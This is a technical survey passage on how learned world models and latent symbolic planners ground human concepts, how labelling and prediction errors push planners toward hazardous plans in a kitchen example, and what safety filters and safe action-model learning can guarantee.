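If a hazard and a safe situation share a latent state, a user can't separate them by showing more examples of what to avoid. A separate safety encoder helps if someone has labelled that hazard in advance. This limitation weakens the appeal of AnySafe, which lets a user forbid something new with a single picture. Its projector takes the world model's latent state as input, so if that state doesn't record the block, a picture of the ball next to the block sets the same constraint wherever the block is.

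A separate safety encoder also needs a real image as input. In the maze, it only had to evaluate the next action from the current image. A planner searching ten steps ahead has no images of the later steps, only latent states that the world model predicted. The safety encoder would need its own predictor, which would also have to track the block.

The same limit applies to words attached after learning. A classifier for "full" can't separate two cups with identical latent states, however good the labels are, just as correct infrared labels didn't fix the colour-only wax filter. If the classifier does no better than chance on new photographs, with equal numbers of full and empty cups, the user knows not to rely on the word. Even if the classifier succeeds, it may be using a difference in latent state that is too small to affect a planner that uses distances.

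Choosing the predicates in advance also creates fibers, since all situations with the same true predicates share a state. With only on(cup, stove) and lit(stove), a full cup and an empty one are identical. But anyone can read the list and see that no predicate covers tea, and a new predicate can have its own classifier that reads the image directly. SkillWrapper, by Yang and colleagues, automates part of this. It requests a new predicate when it finds conflicts in the robot's own experience, which are signs of a contaminated fiber. The same procedure could in principle compare situations the user accepted with ones the user objected to, and it might then request a predicate for tea. That predicate would be of little use, though, if the cup had a lid and the robot had only a camera.

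## Whether learned features line up with human concepts

Even if the encoder keeps every fact the cook cares about, it may spread those facts over the code so that no single bit matches a word. A trained classifier can often recover a fact from many bits. But a user who wants to read the bits one at a time, or type a rule such as "never z3", needs a code whose individual bits roughly match human concepts about the kitchen. Researchers disagree about how often training produces such a code.

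### Many codes fit the same pictures

A representation is disentangled if, roughly, changing one underlying factor of a scene changes only one number in the code. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from pictures alone.

A kitchen in which only two things vary, the height of the flame z₁ and the amount of tea z₂, is enough to show why. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they are independent and follow bell curves. Now define

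u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curves, but raising the flame changes both of them. A decoder that receives u₁ and u₂ can convert them back to z₁ and z₂ and then draw the kitchen, so it produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. A learner that sees only pictures can't tell which code is the real one.

The theorem covers any number of independent continuous factors from two upwards, and the factors don't have to follow bell curves. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one recodings f for which f(z) has the same probability distribution as z, yet almost everywhere

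∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j,

which means that every entry of the new code changes with every original factor. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that aren't independent, but they didn't prove one.

This rules out a method that works on arbitrary data, but a well-chosen method could still succeed on real scenes by exploiting their structure. The follow-up *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concedes that some models may naturally learn the disentangled code. Something must still supply the biases that lead them to it, and those biases must suit the data.

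Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six existing methods on seven sets of simple images with known factors. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick the good models without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another data set. A cook could train twenty encoders and hope that one has a bit for the burner, but would need some labelled photographs to find out which.

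### The same problem with two lamps

The theorem does not strictly apply to Latplan. It assumes continuous features and separate pictures, whereas Latplan learns true-or-false bits from before-and-after pairs. But the same ambiguity occurs with bits. In a kitchen with two lamps, for example, let a be true when the first lamp is lit and b be true when the second is lit. Then c, defined as "a xor b", is true when exactly one lamp is lit.

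| Lamps | Code (a, b) | Code (a, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | 00 | 00 |
| Only the second lit | 01 | 01 |
| Only the first lit | 10 | 11 |
| Both lit | 11 | 10 |

Both codes distinguish all four situations, so a decoder can redraw the pictures from either. If the four situations are equally common, each bit is true half the time and independent of the other bit in its code, so Latplan's usual prior doesn't favour either code. The network may still be biased towards (a, b), because it can compute b from one patch of the picture but needs two patches for c.

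Latplan's sparse prior, which penalises true bits, only sometimes favours the code that people would choose. Suppose bits a and b record whether the first and second lamps are lit, and c records whether exactly one of them is. If each lamp is lit 10% of the time, independently of the other, the code (a, b) averages 0.2 true bits and (a, c) averages 0.28, so the prior favours (a, b), the code that people would choose. If instead both lamps are lit 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each is lit alone 5% of the time, (a, b) averages one true bit and (a, c) averages 0.6. The prior then favours (a, c), which has no bit for the second lamp, because people tend to use the lamps together.

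### What the actions add

A planner's code must also make actions simple, and in this example that settles the matter. The table shows what each switch does to the bits:

| Action | Effect in code (a, b) | Effect in code (a, c) |
|---|---|---|
| First lamp on | add a | add a and c if the second lamp is off; add a and delete c if it is lit |
| First lamp off | delete a | delete a and c if the second lamp is off; delete a and add c if it is lit |
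| Second lamp on | add b | add c if the first lamp is off; delete c if it is lit |
| Second lamp off | delete b | delete c if the first lamp is off; add c if it is lit |

In the first code, turning on the first lamp is a single STRIPS action. In the second, the same movement sometimes adds c and sometimes deletes it, so the planner has to split it into two actions, since a single STRIPS action can't do both. In total, the first code needs four different effects and the second needs six. The second code also uses the same effect for opposite changes, because "add c" turns the second lamp on if the first is off and turns it off if the first is on.

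Training does seem to reshape the code when it has this freedom. Asai and Muise compared a network that learned its code and actions jointly against one that learned its code first and then had to find actions for that fixed code. Neither was consistently better when up to 300 actions were allowed, but with a limit of 100, the jointly trained network predicted the next state more accurately on all six puzzles. In LightsOut, its average error per bit was 0.8%, compared with 4% for the other network.

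But the way the world is wired determines which code makes actions simple, and people's words may not follow that wiring. Suppose the switches are replaced with two buttons, one that flips both lamps and one that flips only the second. Pressing the first button now changes a but not c, since the lamps still match if they matched before, and pressing the second changes only c. The code (a, c) needs four effects and (a, b) needs six, the reverse of the earlier result. The cook's rule is still about the second lamp, but a preference for simple actions now favours (a, c), which has no bit for that lamp.

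Latplan learned 941 actions for LightsOut, while an encoding with one bit per light would need only 512. The excess may be a sign that Latplan's encoding mixes up the lights, but redundant actions could also explain it.

### Two expectations about shared concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has contributed to both sides of an older argument about whether a learner's concepts should match ours at all.

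In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, which they infer but don't observe directly. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. A genocide is taking place in one world but doesn't appear in the pictures, so the person ranks the two about equally, although they would care a great deal if they knew. To serve this person, the AI has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to the person's variable, and its model may contain no match. A milder example is "tidy" in a kitchen, which summarizes where a particular cook likes things to be. Every fact it depends on may be visible in a photograph, yet a robot that learns from lifting and putting down cups doesn't need that summary.

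Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), suggests instead that learned features will roughly match human concepts. Most details of an object make no difference to anything far away from it. Someone across the room needs to know where a cup is and perhaps how full it is, but not how its molecules are arranged. According to the hypothesis, people's ordinary concepts refer to such summaries of the details that matter at a distance, and a wide range of learning systems will find roughly the same ones.

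The best support for this comes from comparing networks that learned separately. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues measured how often image models and language models agree on which items in a collection of captioned pictures are most alike. Better language models agreed more with the image models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement, and they leave open whether that counts as high or low.

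Even complete agreement between networks wouldn't guarantee the cook a readable bit. Recoding the flame and the tea as u₁ and u₂ rotates the latent space without changing any distances, so two networks could match on every neighbour even if only one had a separate number for the flame. The natural abstraction hypothesis is mainly a claim about which information learners keep. It could be true of both lamp codes, since they contain the same information. That would help someone train a classifier to recognise "second lamp lit", provided the classifier can do more than add up weighted bits. A linear classifier can't, so it gets at most three of the four situations right in the code (a, c).

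The evidence for the pointers problem is mostly the theorem and the lamps, which show that a learner can do its job perfectly with variables nobody would choose. How often real networks do this is an empirical question, which researchers have studied most closely in language models.

### What neurons in language models respond to

A neuron here is a hidden unit that outputs one number, which makes it the closest thing in a language model to a single latent feature. For years, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were a poor place to look for concepts because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread their own evidence.

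Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are still not understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He thinks much of the remaining mixture of functions comes from neurons that begin to detect patterns related to the ones they already detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

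He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak a response one includes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

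Other measurements support a more limited version of the claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The study covers one model, has Cammarata as a co-author, and reports that some neurons have several unrelated roles. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, the extra networks that researchers had been training to untangle neurons.

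*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure doesn't count neurons that contribute different concepts in different contexts, which matters for using neurons as predicates because a planner's bit has to mean the same thing in every state. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. "John" is a fair description of its output, but a rule against password cracking that relied on this neuron would also block questions about the Gospels.

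Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can follow how the model recalls it even if no single neuron represents the fact itself.

In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen for what they appeared to represent detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Reading the features can therefore help a user who has no labels.

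### From neurons to a planner's bits

These results carry over only partly to image-trained planners, mainly because of where the human concepts come from. A language model learns from text in which people have already divided the world into words, and Latplan's training data contains nothing comparable.

InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer when Cammarata and his colleagues first studied it. He reports that after improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and no change in size, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated things in one neuron. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to read a small code, but an image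 classifier learns to sort pictures into categories that people have named, and its last layer is the one closest to those names. Latplan and STRIPS-WM are trained without such categories.

A bit is also cruder than a neuron, because it doesn't record how strong a response is. According to Tigges and colleagues, the important part of a neuron's behaviour is its strongest responses, roughly the top and bottom 3%. Weaker responses bring in looser associations. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to sea voyages in general. Latplan sets a bit to true whenever the encoder's output is above zero, however slightly, so a bit that responded strongly to a cup on the stove and weakly to any pot near it would be true for both. The planner also uses false bits, as preconditions and in goals, but a description of what makes a neuron fire need not cover what it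 means when the neuron doesn't fire.

World models such as DINO-WM plan over the encoder's output, whereas the neuron studies examined hidden units inside the network. Each neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers to a shared running total, so a single number in that total may combine contributions from thousands of neurons. If a world model's encoder is built similarly, its hidden neurons could be interpretable even if the numbers the planner compares are not.

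No published study appears to have tested whether people can name the bits of Latplan or a similar planner. Latplan's puzzles would suit such a study well, because in LightsOut only 35 bits ever changed on the test images. Language models would be much harder to study this way. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons for each word or word fragment to keep its predictions nearly unchanged, compared with 14,000 for the smallest.

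Flipping one bit, decoding the result and asking people what changed can produce a misleading label for that bit. In the lamps' code (a, c), flipping c always changes the second lamp and nothing else, so everyone would call c "second lamp". Yet c is false when both lamps are lit, so a rule that keeps c false in order to keep the second lamp off would still allow both to be lit.

It would be safer to have one group of people name each bit from example pictures and a second group use the names to predict its value in new ones. Each bit should be true in half of the new pictures. If it were true in only a tenth of them, someone who ignored the name and always answered "false" would score 90%.

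## How grounding and labelling errors become unsafe plans

Suppose people name one of Latplan's bits "cup on stove", and the name fits 99% of new photographs. A planner uses many bits at once and chooses among many possible plans, and either step can turn a rare error into a common one.

### Where an error can enter a plan

In the original kitchen problem, a full cup stands on the unlit stove, and the safe plan is to lift it, put it on the kitchen table and light the burner. The table of errors shows what happens when one error is introduced at a time. "Hazard" means that the cup is on a lit burner at some point, which the cook's rule forbids.

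| Where | Error | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start state | The encoder places the cup on the table | light | Hazard |
| Start state | The encoder doesn't place the cup anywhere | none | No plan |
| Start state | The cup is already on the table, but the encoder places it on the stove | lift, put down, light | Longer plan |
| Goal | The encoder reads the lit burner in the goal picture as off | lift, put down | Wrong end state (burner off) |
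| Constraint label | "Cup on stove" misses the back burner, where the cup is | light, lift, put down | Hazard |
| Constraint label | "Cup on stove" also covers a cup on the table | none | No plan |
| Preconditions | "Put down" doesn't require the robot to be holding the cup | put down, lift, light | Wrong end state (cup in gripper) |
| Preconditions | "Light" requires an empty cup | none | No plan |
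| Effects | "Light" also moves the cup from the stove to the table | light | Hazard |
| Effects | "Lift" leaves the cup on the stove | none | No plan |
| Execution | The gripper drops the cup back onto the stove | lift, put down, light | Hazard |

In two rows, the faulty and safe plans are the same length, so the planner might return either. These rows cover the back burner and the missing precondition for "put down", which leaves the cup in the gripper.

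An error that makes a hazard look safe often shortens the plan, because the plan no longer has to avoid the hazard, and planners favour short plans. If an error instead makes a safe step look impossible, the planner tends to find no plan at all, which the cook would at least notice.

Careful data collection can produce the error in the row where lighting the stove moves the cup. If the cup was already on the table every time someone lit the stove, an action model in which "light" puts the cup on the table fits every recording. Latplan's learned actions do contain superfluous effects, such as deleting bits that were never true. The recordings can't correct the stove error because the people who made them avoided scorching the cup, so they never lit the stove with the cup on it.

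### Many bits and many plans

If each of n bits is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole state is right with probability pⁿ. STRIPS-WM uses 35 predicates for its dinner table. With 35 bits that are each 99% accurate,

0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.70,

so three states in ten contain at least one wrong bit. With 200 bits, as in Latplan's fifteen-tile puzzle, only 13% of states would be entirely right. To get 99% of 35-bit states right, each bit would have to be 99.97% accurate.

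Real errors are rarely independent, since steam on the camera can flip several bits at once. Between 65% of 35-bit states (if no two errors coincide) and 99% (if they always do) are correct. Many wrong bits also do no harm. The cook's rule depends on only two facts, which would both be right 98% of the time. A goal picture specifies all 35 bits, so it is more likely to contain an error than a short typed goal. In Latplan's tests, noise in the start and goal pictures only slightly reduced the number of valid plans.

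The choice among plans is more worrying. Suppose 100 hazardous plans are cheaper than the best safe one, and the system fails to recognise each as hazardous with probability 1%, independently of the others. The planner returns the cheapest plan that seems acceptable, so it picks a hazardous one if even one of the 100 slips through. The probability of that is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A check that misses one hazardous plan in a hundred therefore lets the planner choose a hazardous plan 63% of the time. Reducing this to 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.01% per plan. Both figures assume that misses are independent. If all the misses have the same cause, such as a pan that hides the flame, they happen together and the probability of choosing a hazardous plan may be as low as 1%. If no two misses ever happen together, that probability reaches 100%.

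A kitchen with several burners and pans could have 100 such plans, although the small kitchen doesn't. Planners that use world models to search over continuous movements evaluate far more. A common setting of the cross-entropy method samples 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in all.

### Shortcuts through impossible states

Latplan provided early evidence that planners find such errors. Takata and Fukunaga (2023), in *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning*, gave it 20 Towers of Hanoi problems that each need seven moves. Using search methods that always find a shortest plan in the learned model, it returned plans for all 20, with an average of 6.45 moves, but only one or two were valid. The others used states or moves that don't exist in the real puzzle, and some were shorter than any real solution. In the 8-puzzle, at most four moves are possible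 from any board, but the learned model allowed about 125 in some states. One invalid plan passed through a board with two zeros.

Takata and Fukunaga also trained the 8-puzzle model with 60 combinations of settings and tried 20 problems with each. Adding up their results by the number of bits gives a clear pattern:

| Bits in the code | Attempts | Plans returned | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 361 | 118 |
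| 100 | 400 | 185 | 120 |
| 300 | 400 | 134 | 134 |

The small codes mostly failed by returning wrong plans, while the large ones failed by returning no plan. This pattern comes from a single puzzle, but a user would much prefer no plan to a wrong one. Choosing good settings normally requires a program that can check whether plans are valid, and anyone who had such a program for a new environment would have little need for Latplan.

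Takata and Fukunaga changed the search instead of the learned model. Their planner decodes each state into a picture and gives priority to states whose mix of light and dark pixels is similar to the goal picture's, since moving a tile doesn't change the total amount of black. This raised the number of valid Hanoi plans from at most 2 of 20 to between 15 and 20, and the number for an 8-puzzle model with 50 bits from at most 9 to 20. The method was slow, averaging 8.3 hours per problem on a photographic 15-puzzle. One version found valid 8-puzzle plans that averaged 30 moves instead of seven.

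The check assumes that actions only move things around, so it doesn't suit LightsOut, where actions change the brightness. Lighting a stove would cause the same difficulty. The check also can't protect the tea, because a cup on a lit burner is a plausible picture.

### Longer searches with worse results

World models have the same problem in another form. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the cross-entropy method and carried out its current plan after every round. In a task where the agent must go through a door in a wall to reach a point, plans made with the world model DINO-WM succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, so the search was working as intended and finding plans that scored better under the model.

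The tests covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so longer searches don't always do this much harm.

The fault on the wall task came from the training data, where the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. As a result, the model underestimated how much each action changed the agent's position. Its error on held-out data looked normal, but the search found plans with excessively large movements that exploited the mismatch. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%.

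The model's predicted cost barely helped to identify the bad plans. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.51 on the wall task and 0.55 on a cube task. The planner had already selected the plans for their good predicted outcomes, so the bad ones looked as good as the rest.

Tian and his co-authors got better results by checking each plan against the states predicted for it. A small network estimates the robot's total movement from two consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalises plans in which this estimate differs from the planned movement. Success rose from 39% to 76% on the wall task and from 64% to 79% on the cube task, without retraining the world model. The check didn't reliably help planners that were already sound, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead trains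 the world model further on trajectories that the planner produces.

These experiments measured missed goals rather than accidents. But a failure classifier applied to predicted states depends on the same predictions, and a planner searching for the best-scoring plan that passes it would likewise be pushed towards plans that the classifier wrongly accepts.

### Hazards missing from the data

Errors are most likely where the model has little data, and people tend to record few accidents. The simulated car that jumped out of a forbidden region is a real counterpart of the imaginary action that lights the stove and moves the cup. Seo and colleagues' remedy is to treat a state as a failure when several predictors disagree about it, and they tested how much this helps.

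The limit on disagreement is set using held-out recordings, so that the filter rarely flags a familiar situation. This controls false alarms but doesn't limit how many unfamiliar hazards the system misses.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the stack. The table covers 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Failed | Not finished | Succeeded |
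|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Ordinary latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 20% | 8% | 72% |

The uncertainty-aware filter halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. The difference between the filters was larger on a real Jenga tower. When the researchers replayed 50 sequences of movements that had brought the tower down, it fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with the uncertainty-aware one.

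The benefit depends on whether the data include accidents. In another test with the car, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 careful runs and added different numbers of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. With no random runs, the ordinary filter was no better than chance at telling safe positions from unsafe ones, while the uncertainty-aware filter was 84% accurate. With 500 random runs, both were 97% accurate. Disagreement between predictors can therefore partly replace recordings of accidents.

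Predictors can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) used Dreamer-type world models to predict 50 steps ahead in four simulated movement tasks. The errors in the predicted body positions kept growing, but disagreement soon fell to normal levels, even when the starting state was unfamiliar. The predictions appeared to drift towards states that were common in training, and the models overestimated the rewards. In the kitchen, the prediction for a tipped cup might drift back to an upright one while all the predictors agree.

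### Detecting and filling the gaps

Hansen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, they argue that these errors come mainly from gaps in the data, and that a model's own signals can locate the gaps. To test this, they built a data set with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks and trained a world model on 200 of the tasks.

They distinguish three kinds of hallucination, meaning a plausible prediction that doesn't match reality. First, the encoder and decoder can redraw a scene wrongly before any prediction starts, such as by showing an unfamiliar maze with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from training. Second, the model can ignore the action, predicting, for example, that a kitchen will look the same whether or not the robot lights the stove. Third, the prediction can take an impossible turn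 after several steps, such as the ball in Pong teleporting back into play after a point. Early mistakes carry over into every later step.

One of their warning signals decodes a predicted state into a picture, encodes the picture again and measures how much the state has changed. Another compares several predictions made from different random numbers, and a third measures how much a prediction shifts while the model is computing it. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with the actual prediction error was about 0.80 in absolute value.

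This is much better than the scores that Tian and his co-authors tested, but Hansen and Wang measured it on recorded sequences that nobody had selected for good predicted outcomes. The two results don't conflict, because a signal that works on ordinary recordings can still fail on the few plans that a search selects.

Hansen and Wang also used the first signal to choose what to record next. They collected 50 new runs for each of ten unseen tasks (and ten familiar ones) and retrained the model. The table gives the planner's average score on the unseen tasks, from 0 to 1:

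| Extra data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the warning signal | 0.325 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| Expert actions | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

The new data made the predicted images much more accurate, but the planner's score improved only modestly. Each task had three test runs, so the smaller differences are also uncertain. "Preventable" therefore seems too strong a word for the control results, although the prediction results support it well.

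The method is also poorly suited to learning about hazards, because it improves the model by sending the robot where the model is likely to be wrong. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a real kitchen the robot might have to light a burner under a cup to learn what happens.

### Comparing predictions with the next image

A robot can also use each new camera image to check its last prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal build a safety filter on this idea. After every action, it measures the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the new image. Recent errors determine a radius q. When the robot proposes its next action, the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the predicted state ẑ:

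V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

Suppose the model predicts a state in which the cup is safely on the table, and that state has a value of 0.4. If recent predictions were accurate, the radius q is small and the filter lets the robot light the stove. If they were poor, q is larger and may also take in a state in which the cup is still on the burner, with a value of −0.3. In that case the filter uses −0.3 and blocks the action.

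The first test used a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as anywhere in the training data. The disagreement signal from Seo and colleagues hardly changed when the car entered the zone, even though its predictors were wrong there. The online correction by Huriot and colleagues reacted too late because it compares two estimates from the same faulty model. Both filters let the car crash. The new filter detected the larger prediction errors and steered the car away in time.

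Cao and Bansal then tested a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In one run, the ordinary filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save, while the new one intervened earlier. When they deliberately made the world model's predictions worse, the new filter had the highest success rate. Seo and colleagues' filter had even fewer failures, but often because it stalled the robot.

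Another 480 trials used a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best older one. But it left more of the simulated runs unfinished.

The filter is most conservative at the start, when its radius is widest. Its main weakness comes later, after a run of accurate predictions has shrunk the radius, because the radius widens again only after a new prediction error. That is soon enough if the error is a small slip on the way to a hazard, but it may be too late if the first sign of trouble is a lit burner under the cup. The encoder also has to read the new image correctly. If steam makes it place the cup on the table in every image, the predictions will match its readings and the radius will stay small.

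### Whether a person could catch the error in time

Replanning after every action fixes some of the errors listed in the kitchen table. If the gripper drops the cup, the next photograph shows it on the stove, and the robot can lift it again before lighting the burner. But a new plan repeats the mistake if the steam is still there or the label still doesn't cover the back burner. In STRIPS-WM's tests, replanning could recover from failed grasps but not from an object that landed between two slots. On Tian et al.'s cube task, replanning raised the unmodified planner's success only from 64% to 70%.

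Decoded pictures can help before the robot moves at all. The kitchen plan has three actions, so the cook would have to check only four pictures. How much they reveal depends on the error:

- If the label misses the back burner, the pictures still show a cup over a flame, whatever the label says.
- If the model moves the cup when the stove is lit, the cup jumps to the table between two pictures.
- If the encoder has misplaced the cup at the start, every picture shows it on the table, and only a comparison of the first one with the real stove reveals the mistake.

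The last case is like Hansen and Wang's maze with the wrong walls, which looks fine to anyone who can't see the real maze. Pictures of the final state can mislead too. Tian and his co-authors found that the predicted end states of failing plans were nearly always as close to the training data as real images were. *MEND* (2026) finds that errors in predicted states are local and become more concentrated as they grow, so software could point the cook to the doubtful part of a picture.

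People seem to benefit from watching a plan. *PerceptTwin* (2026) asked participants to predict whether a robot's plan would work, from either a simulated video or a point-cloud video of the scene. The simulated video helped more with plans that the robot's body couldn't carry out, such as a one-armed robot opening a fridge while already holding something, than with errors of logic. The proposed explanation is that people read the name of an action and imagine a person doing it. However, the simulation has to represent the scene accurately, or it will convincingly show an impossible plan succeeding.

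*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that lets an operator intervene during a task. The operator sees the gripper's predicted path in a headset and holds a trigger to take over. In one example, the operator intervenes when the path heads for the pot before the robot has picked up the carrot. The preview doesn't show what will happen to the tea.

Nobody can watch a headset all day, so it would be better for the robot to request help when needed. Seo and colleagues' system can stop and do this when its predictors disagree about even the safest available action. It did so when the camera view of the Jenga tower differed greatly from the training images. This check would not have stopped the car in the slippery zone, because the car's predictors agreed until it crashed.

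## What can be guaranteed about a plan over learned symbols

Suppose a planner returns "lift, put down, light" with a proof that the cup is never on a lit burner. How far the cook can rely on this proof depends on whether it is about the model, the world, or the meaning of the constraint. A proof about the model shows that every learned state along the plan satisfies the formal condition. A proof about the world shows that the real situations satisfy it too, usually assuming that the encoder assigns the right latent states. A proof about the meaning would show that the formal condition is what the cook meant.

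Fast Downward's guarantees apply only to the model. Some of its plans for Latplan were correct according to the PDDL file but failed in the pictures. To prove that a plan will work in the world, either the system must learn its action model so cautiously that the model can't make false predictions, or someone must work out how wrong the predictions can be and leave enough room for error.

### Assuming the worst about every action

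Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, had in mind settings where even one failed action is too many. Their example is a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside the body and can't stop to replan. The learner receives recordings of plans that worked, including all the facts before and after each action, and follows two rules:

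- A fact is a precondition of an action if it held every time someone took the action.
- A fact is an effect of an action if the action brought it about at least once.

A "fact" here can also be that a proposition is false. Actions that never appear in the recordings are not available to the planner.

Take three recordings of someone lighting the stove. Each time, the burner was off before and lit afterwards, and nothing else changed.

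| Recording | The cup at the time | Preconditions the learner still keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the table, full | Burner off; cup on the table, not on the stove, not in the gripper, full |
| 2 | On the table, empty | Burner off; cup on the table, not on the stove, not in the gripper |
| 3 | In the gripper, empty | Burner off; cup not on the stove |

The only true precondition for lighting the stove is that the burner is off. The learner also keeps "cup not on the stove" as a precondition, because nobody lit the stove with the cup on it.

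Recordings with the same kind of gap earlier allowed a model whose "light" action also moved the cup to the table. The conservative learner can't make this mistake. If lighting the stove did put the cup on the table, either some recording would show the cup moving, and the learner would list this as an effect, or the cup would already have been on the table every time, and the learner would require it to be there. The predicted next state is correct in both cases. Stern and Juba's first theorem generalises this argument to show that whenever the learned model allows an action, the real world allows it too, with the same result. Every plan found with the model therefore works, however few recordings there are.

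The drawback is that the planner can't solve some solvable problems. Suppose the cook wants to warm the tea, which requires the cup to be on a lit stove. If nobody did this in the recordings, the learner forbids both lighting the stove under the cup and putting the cup on a lit stove, so the planner reports that no plan exists.

The cook's safety rule holds in this model only because nobody in the recordings broke it. "Safe" in this work means that actions succeed and have the predicted effects. A single recording of someone lighting the stove under a cup would correctly remove the extra precondition, and the planner could then scorch the cup unless the cook stated the constraint.

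### How many recordings are enough

Stern and Juba also limit how often caution costs the user a plan. Suppose there are |A| actions and |X| state variables with at most d values each, and the recordings and the new problems come from the same source. Then it is enough to have

m ≥ (2 ln d)(|A|/ε)(|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

recorded plans. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner then fails on at most a share ε of the solvable problems.

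The kitchen has five true-or-false facts and five actions, counting the stove and table versions of "lift" and "put down" separately. With ε and δ set to 5%, the formula gives 1,753 recordings. For 200 bits and 400 actions, roughly the size of Latplan's fifteen-tile puzzle, it gives about 2.4 million. These are worst-case figures, and fewer recordings may well be enough.

Even a small ε can make the answer "no plan" unreliable. If 90% of problems are solvable and the planner misses 5% of those, 31% of its "no plan" answers are wrong.

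In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) extended the method to actions that take objects as arguments, so a recording of one truck also teaches the learner about other trucks. The required number of recordings no longer depends on the number of objects. For a small delivery problem, 324 are enough at the same 5% levels. In experiments on twelve standard planning domains, the learner recovered the exact action model from one or two recorded plans. Juba and colleagues also prove that no other safe model consistent with the same recordings can solve more problems. To solve more, the user therefore has to supply more recordings or accept some risk of failure.

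Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, add an optimistic model that includes only the preconditions the recordings prove necessary. They also use failed actions, which Stern and Juba's learner is not given. Before any failure, the optimistic model lets the robot light the stove in every state. Suppose someone tries to light it when it is already lit, with the cup on the table, and the attempt fails. Of the two possible preconditions left after the three recordings, only "burner off" was violated, so it must be necessary. The two models now differ only in whether the cup may be on the stove.

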